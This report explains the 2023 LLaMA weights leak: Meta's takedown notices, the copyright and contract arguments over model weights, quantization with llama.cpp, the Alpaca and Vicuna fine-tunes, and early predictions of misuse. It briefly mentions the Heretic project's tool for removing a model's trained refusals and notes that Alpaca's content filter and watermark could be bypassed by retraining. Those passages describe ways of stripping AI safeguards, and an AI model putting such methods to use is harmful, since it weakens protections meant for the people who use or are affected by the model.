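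The French company Mistral was more open about a similar leak in early 2024. After one of its models appeared on 4chan, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had released it. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, Mensch said the copy carried a watermark. The article doesn't say whether Mistral used the watermark to find the source.

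### The theory that Meta wanted the leak

Some people suspected from the start that the leak was no accident. In *Discussion LLaMA leak and whistleblowing in pre AGI era*, a LessWrong thread, one commenter wrote that Meta had leaked LLaMA "by design", because a model distributed that way was bound to get out. A Slashdot commenter asked whether the leak was a PR stunt, pointing out that Meta had left the pull request with the torrent link open for days. In the letter published by Hawley (2023), the two senators put "leak" in quotation marks and noted that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success.

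Meta had a motive to leak the weights itself. Some of its leaders had wanted an open release, and the leak brought it much of the attention that such a release would have. A Slashdot commenter suggested that a leak would also let Meta disown any harm done by people it had never approved for access.

There is little evidence that anyone at Meta acted on such a motive. The pull request is weak evidence because closing one on GitHub normally leaves its text visible, and the link had already spread across the internet. Meta also disabled the leaked download link in the middle of the night and had copies removed from Hugging Face. It could have done this for show if it staged the leak, but that reasoning would make almost any behavior fit the theory.

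A reply in the LessWrong thread objected more persuasively that Meta had offered OPT-175B, its large model from the year before, only on request, and that model had not leaked. Meta therefore had some reason to expect the same arrangement to work again. The comparison is imperfect because fewer people wanted OPT-175B. It was much harder to run, and Meta had already made the smaller versions available.

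Reports about the vetting also don't settle whether Meta wanted the weights to leak. Another LessWrong user got them quickly after writing "None" in the required field for previous publications, and The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak shows secure AI deployment is more of a pipe dream* mentions many Reddit comments saying that Meta asked few questions. But 80 Level reported that many applicants, including industry researchers, complained of being rejected for no apparent reason. If Meta had wanted the weights to leak, it would have had no need to reject these applicants. Erratic screening by an overworked team would explain both the quick approvals and the unexplained rejections.

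The senators argued mainly that Meta had been careless. They wrote that Meta "should have known" the model would spread widely, and that it seemed not to have seriously assessed the risk beforehand. Carelessness is much easier to argue than a deliberate leak, because Meta had sent complete copies to many people through links that anyone could use.

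## Trying to remove the copies

After the weights leaked, Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face in early March 2023 and to GitHub two weeks later. Hugging Face removed copies of the model. GitHub removed a script that downloaded the model, then restored the script after its author objected. Meta apparently did not pursue the matter further, and no court decided whether it owned a copyright in the weights.

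### The copies on Hugging Face

Meta first tried to remove the Hugging Face copies linked on its own GitHub page. It called them an "unauthorized distribution" in its requests of 6 March, and Hugging Face complied, according to Wikipedia's *Llama (language model)*. Removing the copies stopped new downloads from those pages, but anyone who already had the files could upload them again.

Hugging Face later hosted converted copies of LLaMA, including the largest model. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) says that Meta "gave up" on takedowns as the model spread and people began to contest the takedowns. It cites only Meta's notice to GitHub, which can't show what Meta did afterward. The converted copies are better evidence, because Meta knew how to get files off Hugging Face and seems not to have tried to remove these.

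### The notice to GitHub

Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) bears the date 20 March. A company called OpSec Online sent it on Meta's behalf, and GitHub acted on it and published it the next day. OpSec wanted GitHub to remove Shawn Presser's repository, llama-dl, and to take action against his account. (A repository is a project folder that other users can read and copy.)

The repository held a short script and a page of Presser's notes, but no weights. Anyone could run the script by pasting one command into a terminal, and it downloaded all four models from Presser's mirror at Cloudflare.

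OpSec mentioned neither the script nor the mirror. It identified the copyrighted work only as LLaMA, with a link to Meta's February announcement, and wrote that GitHub was "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading and/or streaming" of Meta's content. Language models are not streamed, so OpSec was probably using a form letter meant for pirated video. Its letter also contains the phrase "Meta Properties", which appeared in the earlier notice that Vice quoted.

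GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* warns that distributing software can still be infringement if it induces users to infringe, and Presser had been open about what his script was for. But the people who ran it were infringing only if copyright covers the weights. Meta would also have achieved more with a notice to Cloudflare, because every working copy of the script depended on the mirror and would have failed without it.

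GitHub applied the notice to Presser's repository and 402 forks of it, which are copies that other users had made in their own accounts. GitHub normally leaves forks alone when it disables the original, because their owners may have changed them or may have their own legal defense. According to GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, the complainant has to investigate the forks and list the infringing ones.

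GitHub makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories. It may disable the whole network if the complainant states that it has reviewed a representative number of forks and believes that all or most infringe. OpSec copied GitHub's suggested sentence into its notice word for word and did not say how many forks it had reviewed.

### Notices and counter-notices

GitHub had a strong incentive to comply. A single copyright claim can bring damages of up to $150,000, and a website full of other people's uploads could face a great many claims. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998, protects such a site from liability for its users' infringements as long as it follows a set procedure. At GitHub the procedure works like this:

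1. The copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the infringing material. The owner states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized.
2. GitHub checks that the notice is complete, publishes it and informs the user. If the complaint concerns only part of a repository, the user gets about one business day to fix it. If it concerns everything, GitHub disables the repository straight away.
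3. The user may send a counter-notice, swearing to a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The user must give a name and address, sign the document and agree to the jurisdiction of a federal court.
4. GitHub forwards the counter-notice to the owner. It restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the owner sues and sends GitHub a copy of the complaint.

GitHub never decides whether the material infringes, and it compares the process to passing notes in class. It restored a repository for Multi Theft Auto, a modification of a Grand Theft Auto game, because the game's publisher had not sued in time. *GitHub Restores Repo of GTA Mod ‘Multi Theft Auto’* specifies that the 10 to 14 days allowed for suing are business days.

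Sending a notice also carries less risk than suing. OpSec swore under penalty of perjury that it was authorized to act for the copyright owner, and under GitHub's rules the oath also covered OpSec's statement about the forks. OpSec did not have to prove that the copyright existed. But GitHub accepts these notices only for copyright complaints and has separate channels for problems such as leaked sensitive data. Meta therefore had to treat LLaMA as a copyrighted work to use the procedure, whatever its real objection to the leak.

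### Presser's reply and the restored repository

Presser published a counter-notice dated 31 March, ten days after the takedown. A chatbot almost certainly drafted it, because the text begins with an instruction to write such a document and to argue that neural networks trained on public data aren't copyrightable. The name, address, phone number, email address and signature were still placeholders in square brackets.

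GitHub requires people to fill in every field, so it could not have acted on the draft as published. Presser must have sent a finished version at some point. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarized a Business Insider report in early 2024, says that the user filed a counter-notice disputing the copyright and that GitHub restored the material. The summary loosely describes the repository's contents as some of the model's "specifications", but it is right about the restoration, because the repository was readable again in November 2025.

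The date is less certain. If Presser sent the finished version on 31 March, GitHub would have restored the repository between 14 and 20 April, after 24 to 30 days offline. This fits Plagiarism Today's remark that the removal was brief. But he may have sent the finished version later, and it may have differed from the draft.

Meta doesn't seem to have sued. Plagiarism Today found no sign of further legal action, and a lawsuit within the waiting period would have kept the repository offline. Meta could have sued later, but US law normally gives copyright owners three years to do so, and for the events of March 2023 that period ended in spring 2026.

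Owners of American works generally have to register them with the US Copyright Office before suing, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide written by the law firm Sidley Austin. A DMCA notice requires no registration, but to sue, Meta would have had to submit the weights to the office. That would have been awkward because the office had published new guidance on AI-generated material on 16 March, four days before the date on Meta's notice.

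### Whether copyright covers weights

By mid-2026, no American court had squarely held that copyright protects model weights. Chambers considers such protection unlikely because a training process, not a human author, produces the numbers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) agrees, but it cites Henderson and Lemley on this point, so it adds little independent support.

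The Copyright Office hasn't settled the question either. Its recent report on AI has parts on digital replicas, AI outputs (January 2025) and training on copyrighted works (May 2025), but none is mainly about who owns a model's weights. Its March 2023 guidance, which Henderson and Lemley apply to weights by analogy, is still the best guide to its view.

In that guidance the Office said it would not register works that a machine produces "randomly or automatically without any creative input or intervention from a human author". It compared a user's prompt to "instructions to a commissioned artist", because the user says what to depict and the machine determines how. Henderson and Lemley think training is similar. Meta's researchers chose the text, the number of layers and the training settings, but nobody chose any of the 65.2 billion numbers in the largest model.

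A reasonable argument for copyright in the weights compares training to photography. A photographer leaves most of the work to a machine but still owns the picture, because choosing the subject, angle and light is creative enough. Training a model also involves many choices, and *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters is enough to make the trainers authors. But a photographer can usually foresee roughly how those choices will look in the picture. No researcher could have predicted a single weight, or would have cared about its value except for its effect on the model's performance.

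Presser's draft never stated this argument about authorship clearly, although it is the strongest one against Meta. The draft offered four others.

The draft mistakenly claimed that most of LLaMA's training data was in the public domain because it was publicly available. Anyone can read a newspaper's website, but the newspaper still owns its articles. Even if the data had been in the public domain, Meta might still have owned the model trained on it, because an author can create a new copyrighted work from old material, for example by making an original selection of public-domain poems.

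Meta would have trouble relying on that possibility, however. Copyright in a selection is "thin", meaning it protects the choice and arrangement of the items but not the items themselves. Henderson and Lemley doubt that gathering whatever is available on the web is creative enough to qualify. Meta did more than that when it combined the crawl with books, code and other sources, but a copyright in that mixture would not automatically extend to numbers calculated from it.

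Facts and ideas are free for everyone, and the draft argued that neural networks mostly learn these. The argument also needs a reason to think that weights contain no protected expression, because a textbook consists largely of facts too, and its author still owns the wording.

One argument against copyright in the weights is that they can't be separated from the information in them. This relies on the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect an expression if there are hardly any other ways to express the same idea. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models weights protected databases* (2024) accepts a similar argument under European law, that each weight is a simple instruction that can take only one form, a number. But another training run from a different random start would have given Meta a model with different weights and roughly the same abilities. The merger argument is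 therefore strong if the "idea" is this exact model, but much weaker if it is any language model of LLaMA's quality.

*Weights are functional.* The US Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection, and courts have repeatedly refused to protect the purely functional parts of software. Meta's own description of weights supports this argument. In a letter to the Copyright Office about a later model, Meta (2024) defined parameters as "the numeric values that determine the behavior" of a language model. Meta took no position in the letter on whether anyone can own those values.

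But compiled computer programs are functional too, and a US appeals court held in 1983 that copyright covers them, even though few people can read the ones and zeros they consist of. People who copy a model's weights normally copy the whole file exactly, much as people who pirate a program do. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, so the ones and zeros still reflect a human author's expression. Weights are not translated from code that a person wrote, so the argument returns to whether they have a human author.

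Meta could have tried one more argument. Language models memorize some of their training text, so a developer could train a model on text it owns and then claim that its copyright in the text covers the weights. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer would risk this argument in court, because authors use the same reasoning to argue that models infringe their copyrights. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* explains that if the weights are a compressed copy of the training set, the copyrights in that set apply to them as well. Meta would then have had to justify its own distribution of LLaMA.

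Meta's claim to a copyright was probably wrong but not absurd, because the comparison with compiled programs was reasonable and hardly anyone had tested the law by March 2023. Meta may have a better claim in Europe, which, unlike the United States, has a separate database right that can reward investment instead of creativity.

### Trade secrets and contracts

Without copyright, Meta would have needed a claim based on secrecy or the license. The strength of that claim would have depended on whom Meta sued.

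| Claim | Approved applicant who leaked the files | Presser | Someone who only used the torrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Possible, but Meta's precautions were thin | Weaker, though he knew the link was private | Very weak, since the files were no longer secret |
| Contract | The best claim available | Weak unless he had accepted the license | Weak |

Chambers calls trade secrets and contracts the main protection for weights. To qualify as a trade secret, information must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Chambers lists access controls, encryption, monitoring and contractual protections as typical steps. Meta vetted applicants, but it sent them links that anyone could use and a license without a confidentiality clause. A judge might well have found these precautions inadequate even before the leak.

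The takedown notices may have helped Meta a little, because a company that ignored public copies of its secret would have a hard time claiming that it cared about secrecy. The notices also gave Meta something to show the two senators, who asked for takedown records in June.

Under contract law, a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Meta's license treated use of the software as acceptance, but US courts usually require that users had reasonable notice of the terms. People who downloaded the torrent never had to click "I Accept". On his page, Presser told readers that LLaMA came with a noncommercial license and warned that Meta's lawyers might come after anyone who sold access to the model, but he didn't ask them to agree to the license.

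Meta lost a similar case in January 2024, when a federal court in California rejected its claim that Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites, had broken the terms of Facebook and Instagram. The terms did not apply because Bright Data had gathered public information without logging in. People who got LLaMA from strangers had even less contact with Meta than Bright Data did.

Even a contract claim against an approved applicant might have failed. Federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. This rule is meant to stop companies from using contracts to control things that Congress left free to copy. Courts disagree about how far it goes. Many follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), which allowed contract claims because a contract requires an agreement and copyright does not. The federal appeals court in New York took a stricter view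 in 2022, in a case that the lyrics website Genius brought against Google for copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that the site could not use its terms of service to control copying instead.

California law governed LLaMA's license, and Henderson and Lemley consider the position of the federal appeals court there uncertain. The ban on commercial use was probably the safer term, since it resembles a demand that businesses pay. The leaker broke the rule against passing on the files, which looks more like copyright.

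### The charge of a double standard

Several critics found it hypocritical that Meta used copyright to protect LLaMA after training it on other people's writing, largely without permission. Plagiarism Today reports that Franklin Graves pointed out the irony at the legal website IPWatchdog, and Business Insider made the same point in its story.

The comparison became clearer when authors sued Meta for training Llama on their books. Meta (2025) argued that this was fair use, an exception to copyright that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It said that copying entire books was reasonable and that no market for licensing them as training material existed or was likely to develop.

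Meta won that case in June 2025 on narrow grounds. According to BakerHostetler's *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against the authors because they had no meaningful evidence that the training harmed the market for their books, and he stressed that his decision would not settle other cases. New lawsuits have followed, including one that the publisher Cognella filed against Meta in May 2026 over the use of its works to build Llama (Cognella, 2026).

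Meta does not appear to have answered the charge of hypocrisy directly, though it could have made a fair defense. Claiming fair use means accepting that the books have copyrights and arguing that a particular use needs no permission. Someone can also own a work that makes fair use of another, such as a parody that borrows from a protected song. And Presser passed on the weights unchanged for people to use as Meta had intended, while Meta used the books to make something different.

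That defense fails against a company that uses LLaMA to train its own model. That company would be doing to Meta roughly what Meta did to the authors. Henderson and Lemley object to developers who rely on fair use for their own training and then use license terms to deny it to competitors. They also suggest that this conflict gives developers a reason to stay out of court, since an unsympathetic judge might limit their rights further. This could explain why Meta sent notices but didn't sue, although suing one popular programmer would have been bad publicity anyway.

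### What the removals could reach

Takedown notices work when a company controls the files and has something to lose by ignoring them. Hugging Face and GitHub both complied quickly, and a single letter was enough to disable 403 repositories. The removals made LLaMA harder to find for people who would only have tried it from a well-known website.

The notices did not affect the torrent, which had no host that could delete the files. Presser had predicted this on his page in early March, writing, "The torrent isn't going anywhere." Based on his measurements, downloading without the mirror would have taken someone on a fast server about four hours longer. GitHub's removal did not shut down the mirror, so people who had already saved the script could keep using it.

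Businesses had more reason to be careful, as they did with the license itself, so Meta's lawyers could discourage commercial use even if they would probably have lost the copyright argument. But some businesses might not be deterred. shawwn recalled that Nvidia had put a similar license on its image generator StyleGAN, but that the website Artbreeder used the model anyway and Nvidia never seemed to mind.

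Meta was still sending legal notices three years later. In May 2026, the Heretic Free Software Project, whose software removes a model's trained refusals, announced it had received one by email from a firm representing Meta. The project took down its modified versions of Llama, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*.

The project's statement was probably sarcastic, but Techyon takes it at face value and describes the project as putting legal compliance first. The project "recanted" its models, as a heretic would, and praised AI controlled by "those who have always known what is best for humanity". It also attacked how Meta had made Llama, set up a mirror of its own software in Germany and began working on ways to distribute models without depending on any one company.

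Meta was in a stronger legal position against Heretic than it had been against Presser. ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* explains that later Llama licenses let Meta end the agreement over any breach and require the user to delete the model. The first LLaMA license did not require deletion. If Heretic had accepted one of the later licenses, Meta could have demanded removal under the contract without relying on a copyright in the weights. Neither Techyon nor AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* gives the legal basis Meta used.

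In 2023, Meta had complained to the host, whose procedure gave Presser a way to get his repository back. In 2026, it wrote instead to the people who had made the files, and they removed them voluntarily. They could remove the files only from repositories they controlled, as AI-Radar notes, and anyone who had already downloaded the modified models could post them elsewhere.

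## Making the leaked model usable

LLaMA disappointed many of the people who tried it in the first days after the leak. In the interview he published as shawwn, Presser recalled a consensus on Twitter that the model was terrible. People had downloaded a base model, code written for expensive hardware, and default settings that made the output worse. Within a month, hobbyists and academics had found cheap ways around most of these problems.

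### Problems with the first downloads

A base model continues text, so people had to write their requests as unfinished documents. In *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, Willison typed "Great pun names for a coffee shop run by otters:" and got a list of cafés named after other animals, such as The Goat and the Giraffe Café, with no good puns. He also couldn't find a prompt that made the model summarize a text. Meta's FAQ, quoted in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (Willison, 2023), had warned about this and advised users to write prompts so that the answer would be the natural continuation.

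The hardware was a bigger obstacle. The instructions from Touvron and colleagues relied on CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its GPUs, and called for eight GPUs for the largest model. Eight A100-class GPUs would cost at least $64,000 to buy, or $16 an hour to rent at Presser's figure of $2 per GPU. Most laptops couldn't run even the smallest model with Meta's code.

Presser blamed much of the bad output on Meta's sampling settings, which control how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is a setting called the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature below one favors the most likely tokens. Presser thought Meta's default of 0.8 was far too high and 0.7 was perfect. He also wanted the program to consider only a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and to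 penalize tokens it had already used, because otherwise LLaMA would "yammer on and on" about the same thing.

Presser was probably right about repetition, but he overstated the importance of temperature. If one token has a probability of 80% and another 20%, a temperature of 0.8 changes these to 85% and 15%, and 0.7 changes them to 88% and 12%. The difference is small, and llama.cpp, which soon became the usual way to run LLaMA at home, kept 0.8 as its default. Repetition was a more obvious problem. When Willison asked the 13-billion-parameter model for puns about beavers, the list ended in "Beaver Beaver Beaver". After changing the settings, Presser found LLaMA's writing close to GPT-3's, though he based this on a few hours of Star Trek prompts.

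### Fitting the models into less memory

Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, solved most of the hardware problem. LLaMA's original files use 16 bits for each weight, enough for 65,536 different values, while a four-bit version has only 16 possible values. To represent the weights more accurately with so few values, the program divides them into small blocks and stores a separate scale for each block.

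Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.14. The program can divide it by 7 to get a step of 0.02 and store every weight in the block as a whole number of steps between −7 and 7. A weight of 0.053 is 2.65 steps, which rounds to 3, so the program later reads it as 0.06. Rounding makes the weights slightly wrong, but the errors partly cancel out when the model adds up thousands of products.

The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. At 4 bits, the largest model needs 65.2 billion × 4 ÷ 8, or about 33 billion bytes.

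| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | llama.cpp in March 2023 (about 5 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 13 GB | 6.7 GB | 3.4 GB | 4.2 GB |
| LLaMA-13B | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB | 8.1 GB |
| LLaMA-33B | 65 GB | 33 GB | 16 GB | 20 GB |
| LLaMA-65B | 130 GB | 65 GB | 33 GB | 41 GB |

The figures in the last column are higher than 4 bits per weight would give because the scales also take up space. In the first version of llama.cpp, every 32 weights shared a 32-bit scale, which added one bit per weight. Willison's computer listed the smallest model's file as 3.9 GB rather than 4.2 GB because it used gigabytes of 1.07 billion bytes.

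The loss of quality was small. By June 2023, llama.cpp's *Inference of LLaMA model in pure C/C++* reported perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Going from 16 bits to the simplest 4-bit format raised perplexity from 5.91 to 6.16 for the 7-billion-parameter model, or about 4%, and from 5.25 to 5.39 for the 13-billion-parameter model, or 2.5%. At 8 bits there was almost no loss.

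On a computer with limited memory, a large model shrunk by quantization worked better than a small one left at its original size. The 4-bit version of LLaMA-13B took up about half as much space as the original LLaMA-7B and predicted text better. Quantization also made the program faster, because it had less data to read for each token. On a MacBook, the time per token for LLaMA-7B fell from 127 to 55 milliseconds.

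Hobbyists used the same idea on graphics cards. *LLaMA Int8 4bit ChatBot Guide v2* (cedrickchee, 2023) preserves a guide that added 4-bit instructions on 9 March, six days after the leak. It lists LLaMA-7B as running on cards with 6 GB of memory, and LLaMA-65B on two 24 GB gaming cards. At 8 bits, the largest model needed 74 GB, which just fits on an 80 GB A100. According to the guide, its 4-bit method, GPTQ, loses no quality. GPTQ uses a more sophisticated rounding method than llama.cpp did, but that claim is too strong for any method that discards three quarters of the bits.

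### llama.cpp

Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp on 10 March, which ran LLaMA on a computer's ordinary processor, without an Nvidia GPU. Gerganov told the Changelog podcast that he had already built 4-bit quantization into an earlier project for speech recognition. When LLaMA came out, he calculated that the largest model would need about 40 GB, which a MacBook could hold. He already had code for a similar language model, so adapting it took him one evening after work.

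The first version of llama.cpp (2023) supported only the smallest model, on Apple's own chips. Gerganov warned that the text usually got much worse after 30 or 40 tokens, and wrote, "I have no idea if it works correctly." But the program produced a token every 55 milliseconds, or about 18 a second, which is faster than most people read.

Other people soon had it running on much weaker machines, according to updates Willison added to his article. On 12 March one user reported running LLaMA-7B on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer with 4 GB of memory, at about ten seconds per token. The next day, a Pixel 6 phone produced one token every 26 seconds. Both were too slow to be practical, since an answer of 100 tokens would have taken 17 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and 43 on the phone. The weights didn't quite fit in the Raspberry Pi's memory, so it probably had to keep fetching parts of them from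 storage. Later in March, llama.cpp's *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++* listed Linux and Windows as supported systems and gave instructions for Android.

In early April, volunteers made a change that was more useful to ordinary PC owners. The program had been copying the weights into its own memory, while the operating system often kept another copy of the same file. The programmer Justine Tunney describes how the volunteers got both to share one copy (Justine, 2023). Tunney said the program now loaded LLaMA 100 times faster with half as much memory, and that a PC with 32 GB of memory could comfortably run the 33-billion-parameter model. A key contributor was an anonymous programmer from 4chan, where the leak had started.

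### Alpaca and Vicuna

llama.cpp made LLaMA cheap to run, but the model still didn't follow instructions. On 13 March a Stanford team announced a version that did. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, describe how they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on examples written by an OpenAI model:

1. They started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project.
2. They showed a few of these to text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model available through OpenAI's API, and asked it to invent more. Willison reproduces the prompt, which requested 20 varied tasks at a time and included three of the human examples.
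3. This produced 52,000 different instructions with answers, for less than $500, or about one cent each.
4. They trained LLaMA-7B to predict the answers. This took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100.

The fine-tuning used 24 GPU-hours, compared with the 82,432 Meta had used to train the base model. At $2 an hour, that is $48 against about $165,000. Alpaca was cheap because Meta had already paid for nearly all of the work. In The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the researchers, attributed much of Alpaca's performance to LLaMA and said the base model was "still a key bottleneck".

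The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 58%, even if the judges were unbiased and the questions were typical. The questions covered everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, and each allowed only one exchange. A model can do well on these by copying another model's style. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca made up facts more often than one might expect from its score. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, when it is Dodoma. Willison pointed out that they had probably tested the full 16-bit model, not the 4-bit version that people were running on laptops.

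The team closed Alpaca's public demo on 21 March, eight days after the announcement. It cited hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", and said the demo had mostly done its job. Gizmodo also mentioned hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, but the team had disclosed these at launch and did not list them as a reason. The demo had screened content with an OpenAI filter and put a statistical watermark in its text. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that people could avoid both by training their own copy.

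Alpaca's code and 52,000 training examples stayed online, and people were already using them to train their own versions. Willison (2023) reported in *Train and run Stanford Alpaca on your own machine* that by 16 March Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, had done so and published instructions. Another version, Alpaca-LoRA, used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A typical grid of weights in LLaMA-7B is 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation can represent the change to this grid as the product of two thin grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096. These have 65,536 numbers in total, 256 times fewer, so training needs much less memory.

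Vicuna followed on 30 March. Researchers mainly from Californian universities had made it by fine-tuning LLaMA-13B on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. They reported that it reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. To get this figure, they had GPT-4 grade both models' answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, then compared the totals. A model with 90% of the points does not necessarily answer 90% as many questions correctly, and GPT-4 was an unreliable judge of mathematics and code. The researchers called the evaluation non-scientific.

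Vicuna was still a real improvement for people running models at home. On a podcast in early May, Willison called it the best model he had run on his own hardware (transcript in simonw, 2023, his GitHub account). But he also said that people had overhyped these models and that none had quite reached GPT-3.5. When he asked Vicuna on his phone who he was, its answer credited him with a philosophy of life he had never heard of.

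### What depended on the leak

Alpaca did not depend on the leak, because Stanford had Meta's approval to use LLaMA. Gerganov told Changelog that he had "submitted a form" for LLaMA and read the terms, but he didn't say whether Meta had approved him. His project contained no weights, and its maintainers deleted any links to them. Both projects could have come about even if the only people using them were those Meta had approved to receive LLaMA.

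The leak gave them a much larger audience. Willison's installation notes offered readers a choice between Meta's form and the torrent, and the guide that cedrickchee preserved linked to torrents of weights already converted to 4 bits. By 5 April, llama.cpp had 19,000 stars, which GitHub users use as bookmarks. That was nearly five times the number of people Meta approved in all of 2023. Many people star projects they never run, but most of the early users probably didn't have Meta's permission.

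Some developers tried to respect the license by publishing only the difference between their model's weights and LLaMA's. If a weight is 0.0312 in LLaMA and 0.0315 in Alpaca, they publish 0.0003. The file is useless by itself, but anyone who has LLaMA can add it to LLaMA's weights to recover the new model. Stanford, which had initially withheld Alpaca's weights, published them in this form in April, as tatsu-lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B* explains. Vicuna's developers did the same. The makers of Pygmalion, a role-play model, published a variant that records which bits differ.

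Stanford released only the difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's. This avoided distributing Meta's weights, and it may have satisfied the lawyers. But anyone with a leaked copy of LLaMA could still reconstruct Alpaca, because the leaked files were identical to the official ones.

### The Google memo

In early April, Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, circulated a document arguing that Google was losing to open-source AI. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published a leaked copy on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, through the consulting firm SemiAnalysis. They stressed that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. Google staff had shared the document thousands of times, according to Fortune (2023).

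In business, a moat is a lasting advantage over competitors. "We aren't positioned to win this arms race and neither is OpenAI," Sernau wrote. He argued that a few weeks of work on LLaMA had already solved problems Google was still struggling with. He also argued that a small model many people could improve in hours might be better than a giant one that took months to retrain. Low-rank adaptation mattered to this argument because people could share their small additions and stack them.

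Sernau was right that adapting models would become cheap and that people would run useful ones at home. In a June 2026 comment quoted by Willison, Gerganov wrote that he had been using Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, almost daily for small programming tasks on his own computers. He runs a successor to the software he wrote for LLaMA.

The claim that size would stop mattering has held up poorly. Developers kept training larger models on more data, and the best closed models are still ahead of the open ones. Fine-tuning didn't remove the bottleneck Hashimoto had described, because somebody still had to pay for a good base model. The open models that stayed competitive came mostly from companies with large training budgets, such as Meta and Alibaba. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, had predicted that open models would trail because closed developers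 could copy whatever open developers discovered. His prediction has been more accurate.

Google and OpenAI also had advantages other than their models. A speaker on the podcast with Willison couldn't see why Google was panicking when it already had people's email, calendars and documents. Another speaker pointed out that a free model still needs GPUs, and few companies can afford enough of them to serve millions of users. Both points look sound in hindsight.

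### Openly licensed replacements

Businesses couldn't legally use LLaMA or anything built from it, so several groups trained base models that they could.

| Model | Developer | Release in 2023 | Largest size at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT | Cerebras, a chip company | 28 March | 13 billion |
| OpenLLaMA | Researchers at Berkeley | Early May (preview), June (full version) | 7 billion, then 13 billion |
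| MPT-7B | MosaicML, a company that sold AI training | 5 May | 7 billion |
| Falcon | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | Late May | 40 billion |

All four came with the Apache 2.0 license, which permits commercial use. Falcon's initial license required successful businesses to pay royalties, but the institute dropped it within days.

These models owed more to Meta's paper than to the leak. The paper listed the sources of LLaMA's training text, and a project called RedPajama used the list to assemble a similar 2.7-terabyte collection, which it published in April. OpenLLaMA's developers trained their model on this collection. Instruction data raised a separate problem, because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models. The software company Databricks avoided this restriction by having its employees write the questions and answers for its model Dolly.

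The replacements were not as good as LLaMA at first. MosaicML said MPT-7B matched LLaMA-7B, but Meta's Llama 2 paper reported MMLU scores of 35.1% for LLaMA-7B and 26.8% for MPT-7B, which is barely better than guessing. Falcon's 40-billion-parameter model scored 55.4%, slightly below the smaller LLaMA-33B and eight points below LLaMA-65B. By June 2023 a business could choose among several legal alternatives, but people willing to ignore Meta's license could still get a better model from the torrent.

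## Working out how much harm the leak did

In March 2023, people disagreed about what would happen now that anyone could download LLaMA. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, expected "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts", according to The Verge. (Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords or money, usually with a fake email.) More than three years later, there are a handful of documented cases of people using LLaMA or a later version for something harmful or unsavory, but none of them clearly depended on the leak.

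### The predictions of March 2023

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubted that a wave of abuse was coming. In Normal Tech's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, they wrote that people had been able to download models such as GPT-J for years, yet nobody had documented a malicious use outside a research study. They didn't count students who cheated on homework or a news site that ran error-filled AI articles, because those people wanted to save time or make money, not to hurt anyone. Many such cases had come to light, so malicious ones probably would have too if they existed.

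Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that text was already cheap to produce, and that a scammer's main problem is finding the few people who will fall for the scam. They relied on a paper claiming that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. They added a correction after a researcher who had done fieldwork in Nigeria objected that scammers' stories had become more plausible over time. If plausible stories work better, a tool that writes them well is worth more to scammers than the two had assumed.

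They also understated how much LLaMA improved on earlier downloadable models. They called GPT-J only slightly less capable, but GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger model from the same group, scored about half as high on MMLU as the largest LLaMA. The gap matters less for scams than for most uses, since writing a fake email from a bank takes little knowledge of law or chemistry.

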